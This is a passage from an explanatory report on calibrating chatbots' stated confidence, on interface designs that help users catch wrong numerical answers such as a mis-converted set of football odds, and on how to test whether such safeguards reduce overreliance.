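Better discrimination reduces the share of valid answers that the filter discards, but slowly. With an AUC of 0.85, the filter would still discard about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. Yona and colleagues find that published AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and both of Kale's maths results are in that range.

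For calculations, a builder can have a program recompute low-confidence answers instead of discarding them. A false alarm then wastes a fraction of a second instead of a valid answer. If recomputing is that fast, the builder may as well do it for every calculation and keep the confidence ratings for questions that a program can't settle, such as which tax rule applies.

### Training models to rate themselves better

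Developers can make stated confidence more accurate by giving models the same kind of feedback that helps human forecasters. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with a reward based on the Brier score. If *p* is the stated confidence, a right answer scores 2*p* − *p*² and a wrong one scores −*p*². At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 20% confidence scores only −0.04.

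| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The model gave almost as many wrong answers as before but rarely gave them with high confidence. Its ratings scored 0.166, better than the 0.230 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy, so the ratings must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, rather than just being lower across the board.

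Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable, so that other software could look up the missing fact. Combined with a check on the model's internal activity, this system flagged 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 before training. But the model was wrong far more often than right, so it had few right answers to flag by mistake.

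A model trained with this kind of reward learns only from the confidence ratings it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who marked medical calculations.) The three small open models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, so the models had little chance to learn that a low rating can be rewarded. After training with the same reward as above, Qwen3-8B scored 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

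Their remedy is an extra stage before the reward-based training. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers give each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of right attempts and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, the share is 40%, so each right answer gets a target of 70% and each wrong one a target of 20%. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence, and prevent it from learning to copy the reasoning in the wrong answers.

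| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, maths | AUC, maths | Calibration error, general questions | AUC, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Extra stage, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All the training questions were mathematical. The improvement carried over to general questions, but the calibration error remained about twice as large there as on maths. A developer who trains a model to rate its confidence in its sums can't assume that its ratings will be equally good for pension rules. Even before the extra training, discrimination was better on maths than on factual questions, as in Kale's study.

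These were small models in research settings. A user can't tell whether a commercial chatbot has had such training, or whether the training covered the kind of question they are asking.

### What people make of a confident answer

Most users never ask a model to rate its confidence, but infer it from the way the model writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. In its experiments, 301 people in the United States read a model's answers with its explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The multiple-choice questions came from subjects in which most participants had no expertise.

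The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer. Chat applications don't show this probability. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

| AUC | Model's internal confidence | People reading its ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
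| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability, but very little of it reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. When they had to answer for themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

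In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each response opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or just the answer. People trusted the answer less when the wording was less certain, as they should. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

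A long, step-by-step explanation of the football conversion may make the wrong answer, 55.8%, more convincing without making the error easier to see, unless the reader checks each step.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

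The benefit is simulated, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording was consistently reliable. Real users might gain more as they learned that the phrases were reliable, or less as they stopped noticing them. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Even with matched wording, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They were better at recognizing doubtful answers but did not know enough about the subject to correct them. Doubt about a number helps non-expert users more when they can act on it, for example by redoing the sum or looking up the rule.

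## Presenting answers so that people check them

The layout of the screen can determine whether a user who doubts a number needs five seconds or five minutes to check it. Designers can therefore make checking easier, even though they can't turn users into experts on odds or pensions.

### Making the check cheaper than the task

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea on 731 people in five studies, mostly by asking them to find the way out of a maze. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone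 who traced it could find the mistake.

In the first study, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the suggested route made no clear difference at either level, probably because solving those mazes took little more effort than tracing the route. On the hardest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted route reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted.

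In the second study, people got the route in words, such as "left, up, right". This was the same information, but they had to match each word to the maze, and they accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no route. A paragraph of worked steps under a chatbot's answer may have the same weakness.

The researchers then made the mistake very obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, and the colouring required software that could locate the error. A product with that ability could often correct the answer itself.

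People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for a correct maze. But a reward did not make students more suspicious of a calculator that gave wrong answers, perhaps because the reward was only a chance to win a gift card and they had no reason to doubt a calculator.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. Arithmetic is one of the easier tasks to verify. A user with a calculator can check the line "0.667 ÷ 1.048 = 0.636" in a few seconds, although the line doesn't help the user decide whether 0.667 was the right number to start from.

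### Laying out the worked steps

If the steps are easier to follow, people should find more mistakes in them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student judged ten worked solutions to school maths problems, all in one of four formats:

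- **Plain text:** the usual paragraph of steps.
- **Interactive text:** the same steps, which the student moves through one at a time.
- **Code-like view:** one line for each calculation, with named quantities.
- **Graph:** a box for each quantity, with arrows showing which numbers produce which.

The three interactive formats also kept the problem and a summary of its figures beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

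In an example on the study's project page, the problem is to find the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In the graph, arrows lead from 60 inches to 5 feet, from 120 inches to 10 feet, and from both lengths in feet to 50 square feet. If a solution left out the conversion, an arrow would run straight from inches to square feet, which is easier to spot than a missing sentence in a paragraph.

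Each student checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. The students marked each solution as correct or incorrect and named the faulty step in any they thought was incorrect.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like view | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
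| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. No two formats, including plain text, differed significantly in how long students took.

The first column of results is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Identifying the faulty step is a better test, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually be wrong. On that test, the graph format scored 19 percentage points higher than plain text.

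The paper also reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The separate comparisons between formats have different values and support the main finding.

Each student saw one example of each of nine types of error, including calculation errors, wrong unit conversions and wrong formulas. The interactive formats tended to do better on most types, but Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single type. With about 31 students per format, a gap of 10 or 15 points could easily be due to chance. Designers therefore can't tell from this study whether a graph is better at exposing wrong formulas than calculation errors.

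It also can't separate the effects of the colours, the summary and the step-by-step controls, because all three interactive formats combined several of these features. The students' ratings suggest that they liked the controls more in the graph, where 97% were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, than in the code-like view, where 57% were.

The experiment probably made errors easier to find than they would be in ordinary use. The students knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for a number just want the answer. The students had also all taken a maths course beyond high school and were judging problems written for children. A clear graph of the odds conversion could show non-experts that the model had added 1 to each of the odds, but they would still have to know that this was wrong.

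### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most people aren't looking for errors when they read a chatbot's answer, and an explanation can then do harm. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment with 308 American adults. (These are not the Kim and colleagues who compared models' errors.) Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions after reading replies from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

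| Contents of the reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time when the reply was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without either, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

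The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. When half the assistant's replies were wrong, people gave the right final answer 52.6% of the time if they saw only sources and 51.5% if they also saw an explanation. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The two formats do equally well when the assistant is right about 57% of the time. Current chatbots are well above that on many questions, so showing both sources and an explanation would usually produce more right answers. A designer mainly worried about one expensive mistake, such as a wrong pension limit, may still prefer sources alone.

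Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links and didn't click. Clicking roughly doubled the time they spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. People chose whether to click, so some of the gain in accuracy may be due to more careful people clicking more often.

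The sources in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which a chatbot's sources may not be. Even real sources can mislead, as with the physicians who gave up right answers when they thought a source supported the system's wrong one. For a calculation, the best source is usually the exact line of a tax table or loan agreement, shown beside the figure so the user doesn't have to open a link.

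Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, a share of just under half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

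The contradictions arose naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result also shows that a visible clue does little without help, since about seven in ten people still accepted the answer when the figures that disproved it were in the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. In the Brazil example, it would only have to divide 213 by 430.

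### Highlighting uncertain figures

Designers can also direct users' attention by colouring the figures to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people had to choose between two cars for a delivery business by dividing each car's cargo space by its length.

The first experiment, with 90 people, had no highlighting. Those who used a tool built on GPT-3.5 took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those who used an ordinary search engine. Both groups did equally well on routine comparisons. The last comparison included a car for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and 47% of the model's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. The wrong figure was abnormally small for such a large car, but nobody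 who saw it asked about that measurement again.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on the older GPT-3. For some of them, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red marks alone, and 58% with red marks for doubtful figures and green for the rest. Most people who saw colours made more than one query, which took extra time, while most of the others decided after one.

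These gains are large, but the researchers tested under favourable conditions. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison. The red marks therefore tended to fall on wrong figures, and anyone who asked again got the right ones. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake. It might also be confident in a wrong figure such as 55.8%, and marking that figure green would be worse than leaving it unmarked.

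Highlighting worked less well on computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers had ten minutes to correct each of three faulty programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the pieces of code the model had given a low probability, and once with highlights on the pieces earlier programmers had changed most often.

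| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, but the programmers were clearly faster with the highlights based on likely changes than with those based on probability. The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code and missed obvious errors. One programmer called them "noise" and ignored them. The programmers rated even the likely-change highlights as only neutral for usefulness, partly because they could see that something was wrong but not how to fix it.

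Good highlights can also make people less careful with everything else, which is efficient if the rest is right. Without any highlights, the programmers left 79.3% of the code unchanged. When the tool marked the pieces most likely to need changing, they left 87.1% of the unmarked code unchanged.

Deleting a single highlighted character made one program pass all the tests but left a rare case broken. Three of the nine programmers who had that highlight submitted the program with that fault, as did five of the 21 who didn't. The highlight may not have caused the mistake, but the three who made it with the highlight finished sooner, in 6.8 minutes on average.

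Highlighting the facts that support an answer carries a similar risk. *HoT* (2025), which presents a method for doing this, warns that the highlights can raise people's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Marking suspicious steps in long solutions

Current models may write a hundred or more steps before they answer, too many for most users to read. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that looks for errors in these long chains of steps and draws a map of them.

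ReasonDiag splits the text into sentences and uses a language model to work out which earlier steps each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web search results. For logical claims, it translates the steps into formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It shows suspicious steps in red and draws arcs from each to the later steps it affects.

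In one trial, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI examined a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem. She clicked on the final answer and followed a red path back to a subtraction. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but had not reduced the thousands digit. She would have had to check dozens of steps to find the error by reading.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector, ReasonDiag, on 13 long solutions with 1,171 checkable sentences, which people had marked by hand. On average, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence caught fewer errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms (43% of its flags were correct). Nearly half of ReasonDiag's false alarms occurred because it misjudged an early step and the mistake spread to the steps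 that depended on it.

The researchers accepted more false alarms in order to catch more errors, because a user has to check only one step after a false alarm but has to search the whole text if they suspect a missed error. This tradeoff is reasonable for someone who has set out to diagnose a solution. It suits a budgeting app less well, since users who find that most warnings are mistaken may stop reading them.

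The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. The study had no comparison group, and ratings don't show whether people found more errors than they would have by reading the text. Several disliked the clutter when many lines crossed, and one said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The system also needs the model's reasoning steps, but as of March 2026, the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps showed users only a summary of them.

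### Asking for an estimate first

A designer could also hide the chatbot's figure until the user has typed a rough guess. The guess would give the user something to compare with the answer, but there is little direct evidence that this works.

The closest evidence comes from research on cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on a system's advice, for example by delaying its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. This is a problem for commercial products, because users can switch off a feature that annoys them or move to a competitor.

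Two other results are also discouraging. Delaying the calculator's false answers didn't make students more suspicious. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, some physicians gave up right answers that they had committed to before seeing the AI system's advice.

An estimate is more likely to help when the user has some sense of the right size, as with the total for an order of goods. For the football match, a user who guesses that the home team has a 60% chance is 4.2 points away from the wrong answer and 3.6 points away from the right one, so asking for a guess would make more work for the user without exposing the error. A sensible compromise is for the software to request estimates only for bills, quantities and similar everyday figures, and to point out any large gap between the estimate and the model's answer.

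### A display for the football odds

The same findings suggest how an app could present converted odds. The user types in the odds, the model replies, and an ordinary program tests the reply against the properties that every right answer must have. For the wrong reply, the screen would contain the following:

| Item | Value | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal odds entered | 1.50, 4.20, 7.00 | Pass: all above 1 |
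| Booksum | 1.048 | Pass: between 1 and 1.10 |
| Probabilities in the reply | 55.8%, 26.8%, 17.4% | Pass: total 100%, in the right order |
| Probability × odds | 0.84, 1.13, 1.22 | **Fail:** should be equal and below 1 |

The program has to use the odds that the user entered, not the model's own copy, which may contain a misreading.

A non-expert learns little from the word "fail", so the warning should explain the consequence: "On these figures, a £1 bet on the away win would return £1.22 on average. Bookmakers rarely offer that." The warning should appear next to the 17.4%, in a strong colour, with a button that recalculates the answer. The maze experiments suggest that marking an error where it occurs works better than describing it elsewhere on the screen, and the programmers' complaints suggest that people need to know what to do next.

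Passed checks should be less prominent than failed ones. A column of green ticks could make users less careful about what the program hasn't checked, and in the car experiment green marks added little to the effect of the red ones.

The checks must also match the method, because a test for equal products would wrongly flag a correct answer from the power method. The app should therefore ask the model which method it used and recompute the answer with that method. Loosening the test to also accept products that fall from the favourite to the outsider would let some wrong answers through.

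An app that can run these checks can also do the conversion itself, and it should for a task this simple. The wrong formula would then never appear on screen, and the display would mainly need to let the user confirm the inputs. With a line such as "£1 on the home win pays back £1.50, including your £1 stake", a user can check the betting slip instead of having to decide which formula applies.

Some errors would still get through. If the user typed 4.02 instead of 4.20 for the draw, the booksum would be 1.058 and the probabilities 63.0%, 23.5% and 13.5%. Every check would pass because the program would be using the same mistyped odds. Importing the odds directly from the bookmaker would prevent this, but the user could still misunderstand what the odds cover. In a cup tie, they might be for the result after 90 minutes, while the user wants to know a team's chance of reaching the next round,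 which may depend on extra time and penalties. The display wouldn't reveal this mismatch unless it also stated, beside the odds, which result they were for.

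## Measuring whether a safeguard works

To find out whether the odds display stops people from acting on wrong numbers, an app's builder has to watch people make decisions with and without it. Counting the errors that the software detects isn't enough, because people can ignore a warning.

### Setting up the test

In a simple version of the test, every participant sees the odds for 20 football matches, reads a chatbot's conversion of each set, and decides whether to place a £1 bet. A randomly chosen half see only the chatbot's reply, while the rest see the same reply with the display.

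Participants should be people who can't convert odds. A short quiz can identify them, for example by asking what £1 at 4.20 pays back and what probability that implies. The quiz should come after the bets, because questions about the stake would hint at where the errors are.

Next, the evaluator needs wrong answers. Mistakes that a model made by itself are the most realistic, but there may be too few of them, or they may all be of one kind. Planting errors allows equal numbers of each type:

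- **Input:** the draw is at 4.02 instead of 4.20.
- **Set-up:** the formula is for odds that exclude the stake.
- **Arithmetic:** 1/4.20 comes out as 0.248 instead of 0.238.
- **Report:** the closing sentence swaps the home and away figures.

For questions about tax or pensions, the evaluator should also plant errors of omission. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review tools on them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information, so a test with only wrong statements would not have revealed this weakness.

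The evaluator then chooses what share of the answers will be wrong. If only 3% are wrong, which may be realistic, 54% of people who read 20 answers will see no errors (0.97^20 is 0.54). One compromise is to give some participants six wrong answers in 20 and others only one, then compare how the two groups behave.

Participants should not know that the test contains errors, but they still have to consent to taking part. Jones and colleagues told people in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. That explanation is essential here because participants might otherwise go home believing the wrong formula.

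The evaluator should withhold the correct answers until the end of the study. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, their always-wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time, compared with 48% without that feedback. Such feedback trains participants in a way that everyday use rarely does.

The test should also include correct answers, since a safeguard can do harm by making people reject them. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a tool that flagged every sentence could have scored 100 out of 100.

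Finally, the evaluator records what participants decide, and asks only at the end whether any figures seemed wrong. A bet on the away win looks profitable only to someone using the wrong figure of 17.4%, so the decision gives some evidence of whether the participant relied on it. Suspicion doesn't show that a participant stopped relying on a figure, since the students who distrusted LaCour and colleagues' faulty calculator kept using it.

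Participants should have a calculator and a browser, and the software should record when they use them. Jones and colleagues told people not to consult outside sources, which suited a study of persuasion but here would make it impossible to see who looks things up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment that logged link clicks and searches and asked people which sources they had relied on.

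### What to count

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong answers that drew a warning ÷ all wrong answers |
| False alarms | Right answers that drew a warning ÷ all right answers |
| Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers that people acted on ÷ all wrong answers |
| Right answers rejected | Right answers that people refused to act on ÷ all right answers |
| Time spent | Average time per answer, separately for right and wrong answers |

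Warnings can come from a program or from a person who says that a figure looks wrong. Even when a safeguard catches most errors, users may accept many wrong answers. Suppose a display flags 240 of 300 wrong answers, but users ignore 60 of those warnings and also accept 55 of the 60 it missed. The display has caught 80% of the errors, but users have accepted 38% of the wrong answers.

A safeguard can raise users' overall accuracy while doing little to help them catch the model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the overall gain would be about 16 points, and almost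 all of it would come from people accepting correct answers.

Users' speed and confidence are also poor substitutes for counting the errors they catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an AI agent. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted measures it directly. Many studies use other measures, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review. The simplest is how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but someone may have reached that answer alone. To avoid this problem, some researchers ask for an answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch. For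 numbers, they can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A user who guesses 60% for the home win, reads 55.8% and settles on 57% has a weight of advice of 0.71. The score would be the same if 55.8% were correct, so researchers have to report scores for right and wrong advice separately.

Measures that depend on the user's first answer also work poorly for non-experts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) defines overreliance as adopting wrong advice after first being right. By that definition, a person who did not know what the odds meant and accepted the chatbot's 55.8% did not overrely on it.

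Ibrahim and colleagues identify three other problems with applying the older measures to chatbots. A conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. A reply can be partly right, so a user may sensibly keep its formula and discard its number. And people use the same chatbot for tasks with very different standards of success, some of which have no correct answer.

Researchers have proposed measuring how much of a reply people adopt, how their reliance changes over a whole conversation, and whether they check the reply, for example by opening a source. They also propose measuring outcomes, and define overreliance as relying on a model and failing to get the desired result. That definition makes sense for career advice but works poorly for probabilities. If a model correctly gives the home team a 63.6% chance of winning, people who rely on that number and bet on the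 home team will still lose more than a third of the time, and those losses shouldn't count as overreliance. When a question has a correct numerical answer, it is better to compare the model's number with that answer.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a program checks 1,000 answers. It catches 80% of the wrong ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the right ones. The table shows the results when 30 of the answers are wrong and when 300 are.

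| | 30 wrong answers | 300 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 24 | 240 |
| False alarms | about 49 | 35 |
| All warnings | about 73 | 275 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 33% | 87% |
| Errors missed | 6 | 60 |
| Answers the program judges correctly | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| The same for a program that never warns | 97% | 70% |

If 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a program that flags nothing is 97% accurate, because it is right about the other 970. It can therefore score higher than a program that catches most of the errors but also flags some right answers. This makes accuracy a poor measure of a safeguard when most answers are right. The share of errors caught and the share of right answers flagged are more informative, provided that the evaluator reports both.

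If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of right answers flagged, then:

share of warnings that are real = *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

When 3% of answers are wrong, even a small *f* produces many false alarms. This program flags 5% of right answers, and it would have to flag no more than about 2.5% for at least half of its warnings to be real.

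A study in which 30% of answers are wrong can therefore make a safeguard look better than it will be in use. Participants learn that a warning nearly always means an error, but customers of the finished product find that two in three warnings are mistaken. If they then ignore half the warnings, the safeguard will help them avoid only 12 of the 30 errors.

Warnings that don't point to a particular mistake may be even easier to ignore. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey in which people responded well to advice to double-check a result but disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes. The survey did not test whether either message changed what people do.

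The program can be useful even if only one in three of its warnings is real. If each warning takes two minutes to investigate, users spend about six minutes for every error they find. Without the program, they would have to check all 1,000 answers and would spend 67 minutes per error.

The rarity of errors also affects the people checking for them. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed students' judgements of blood cell images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1%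 of them on average. They also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so they had become more inclined to say that nothing was wrong.

With majority voting, the miss rate rose as Epping and colleagues added more judgements per image. When each person is more likely to miss a target than to see it, most of a group will usually miss it too.

If a study includes more errors than users would normally see, an evaluator could correct for this by putting its catch rate and false-alarm rate into the formula with a realistic error rate *e*. This works for a program, whose rules don't change with the number of errors. For people, the result is probably too optimistic, since someone who catches 80% of errors when 30% of answers are wrong may catch far fewer when only 3% are. The experiments on this effect used images, so its size for numbers is unknown. Testing two groups at different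 error rates would help measure it.

Many countries require airports to plant false threats, mainly to train screeners and monitor their work. Software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and if the screener spots it, a message immediately explains that it was a test. The practice might also help screeners miss fewer real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched 250 displays for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, and it was largest for targets like the planted ones.

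A company that employs people to review a chatbot's financial answers could plant errors in the same way, and would probably need to include wrong formulas as well as wrong sums. Planted errors make people more careful, so the company would be measuring its reviewers at their most alert. Planting wrong figures in answers to customers would be irresponsible, because a customer might act on one before learning it was a test.

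### What each study design can show

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced errors | Whether people notice a wrong number when nothing tells them to look | How well they could check if they tried |
| Announced errors | How well people can find a mistake in a given format | How often they would look for one |
| Payment for correct decisions | What people do when a mistake costs them money straight away | What they do when the cost is uncertain or years away |

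Tests that don't warn participants about errors, such as the calculator experiments by LaCour and colleagues, come closest to everyday use. But participants who notice one error may start to look for others, so the evaluator should report results for the first error separately and vary which type of error comes first.

When participants know that errors are present, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, their results set a rough upper limit on what ordinary users would catch. This design is good for comparing layouts because every participant is trying to find the mistake, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the layout.

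In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid to use the AI tool, and a careless bid could lose them money. The software drew a price at random, and people paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least as much. Their best strategy was to bid exactly what the attempt was worth to them. Someone who valued it at 25 cents but bid 35 might have to pay 30, and if they bid 15, they could miss a chance to buy it for 20. A bid of 27 cents for a chance at the 50-cent reward therefore suggests that the person expected to succeed about 54% of the time. Bidding is more informative than asking people how much they trust a tool, but it measures their willingness to use the tool, not their ability to spot a wrong answer.

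An evaluator can combine the designs by running an unannounced round first, then telling participants about the errors and repeating the test with new answers. If people catch 20% of errors in the first round and 70% in the second, they can check the answers but often don't, so a well-placed warning could help. If they catch 20% and then 25%, they can't find most of the errors even when they try, so the app should check for them.

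### How often people check

Surveys suggest that most people check chatbots' answers. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 890 gave a usable answer to a question about checking. Of these, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), at least 92% of students who had used a model for an assignment reported verifying its output in some way.

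Some of this checking would not expose a wrong number. The students most consistently checked answers by reasoning through them themselves, which can miss a mistake that an outside source would reveal. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. To someone new to betting, a home win at 55.8% would not look suspicious or contradict anything they know.

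Records of real conversations show less checking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbots. About three-quarters of the replies responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. After a user accepted an answer, their next message was a check 8.2% of the time and a challenge 10.1% of the time.

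Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers.

These figures can't show how often people verify what they read. The conversations don't record when a user opens a calculator, and "Are you sure?" counts as a check although it may achieve little. The data also leave out people who take a number and leave without replying, which probably makes users look more sceptical than they are. Users had also chosen to share many of the conversations publicly.

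Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning, though they may have tested these products outside the chat. Users might also be less likely to check a neat spreadsheet of loan repayments.

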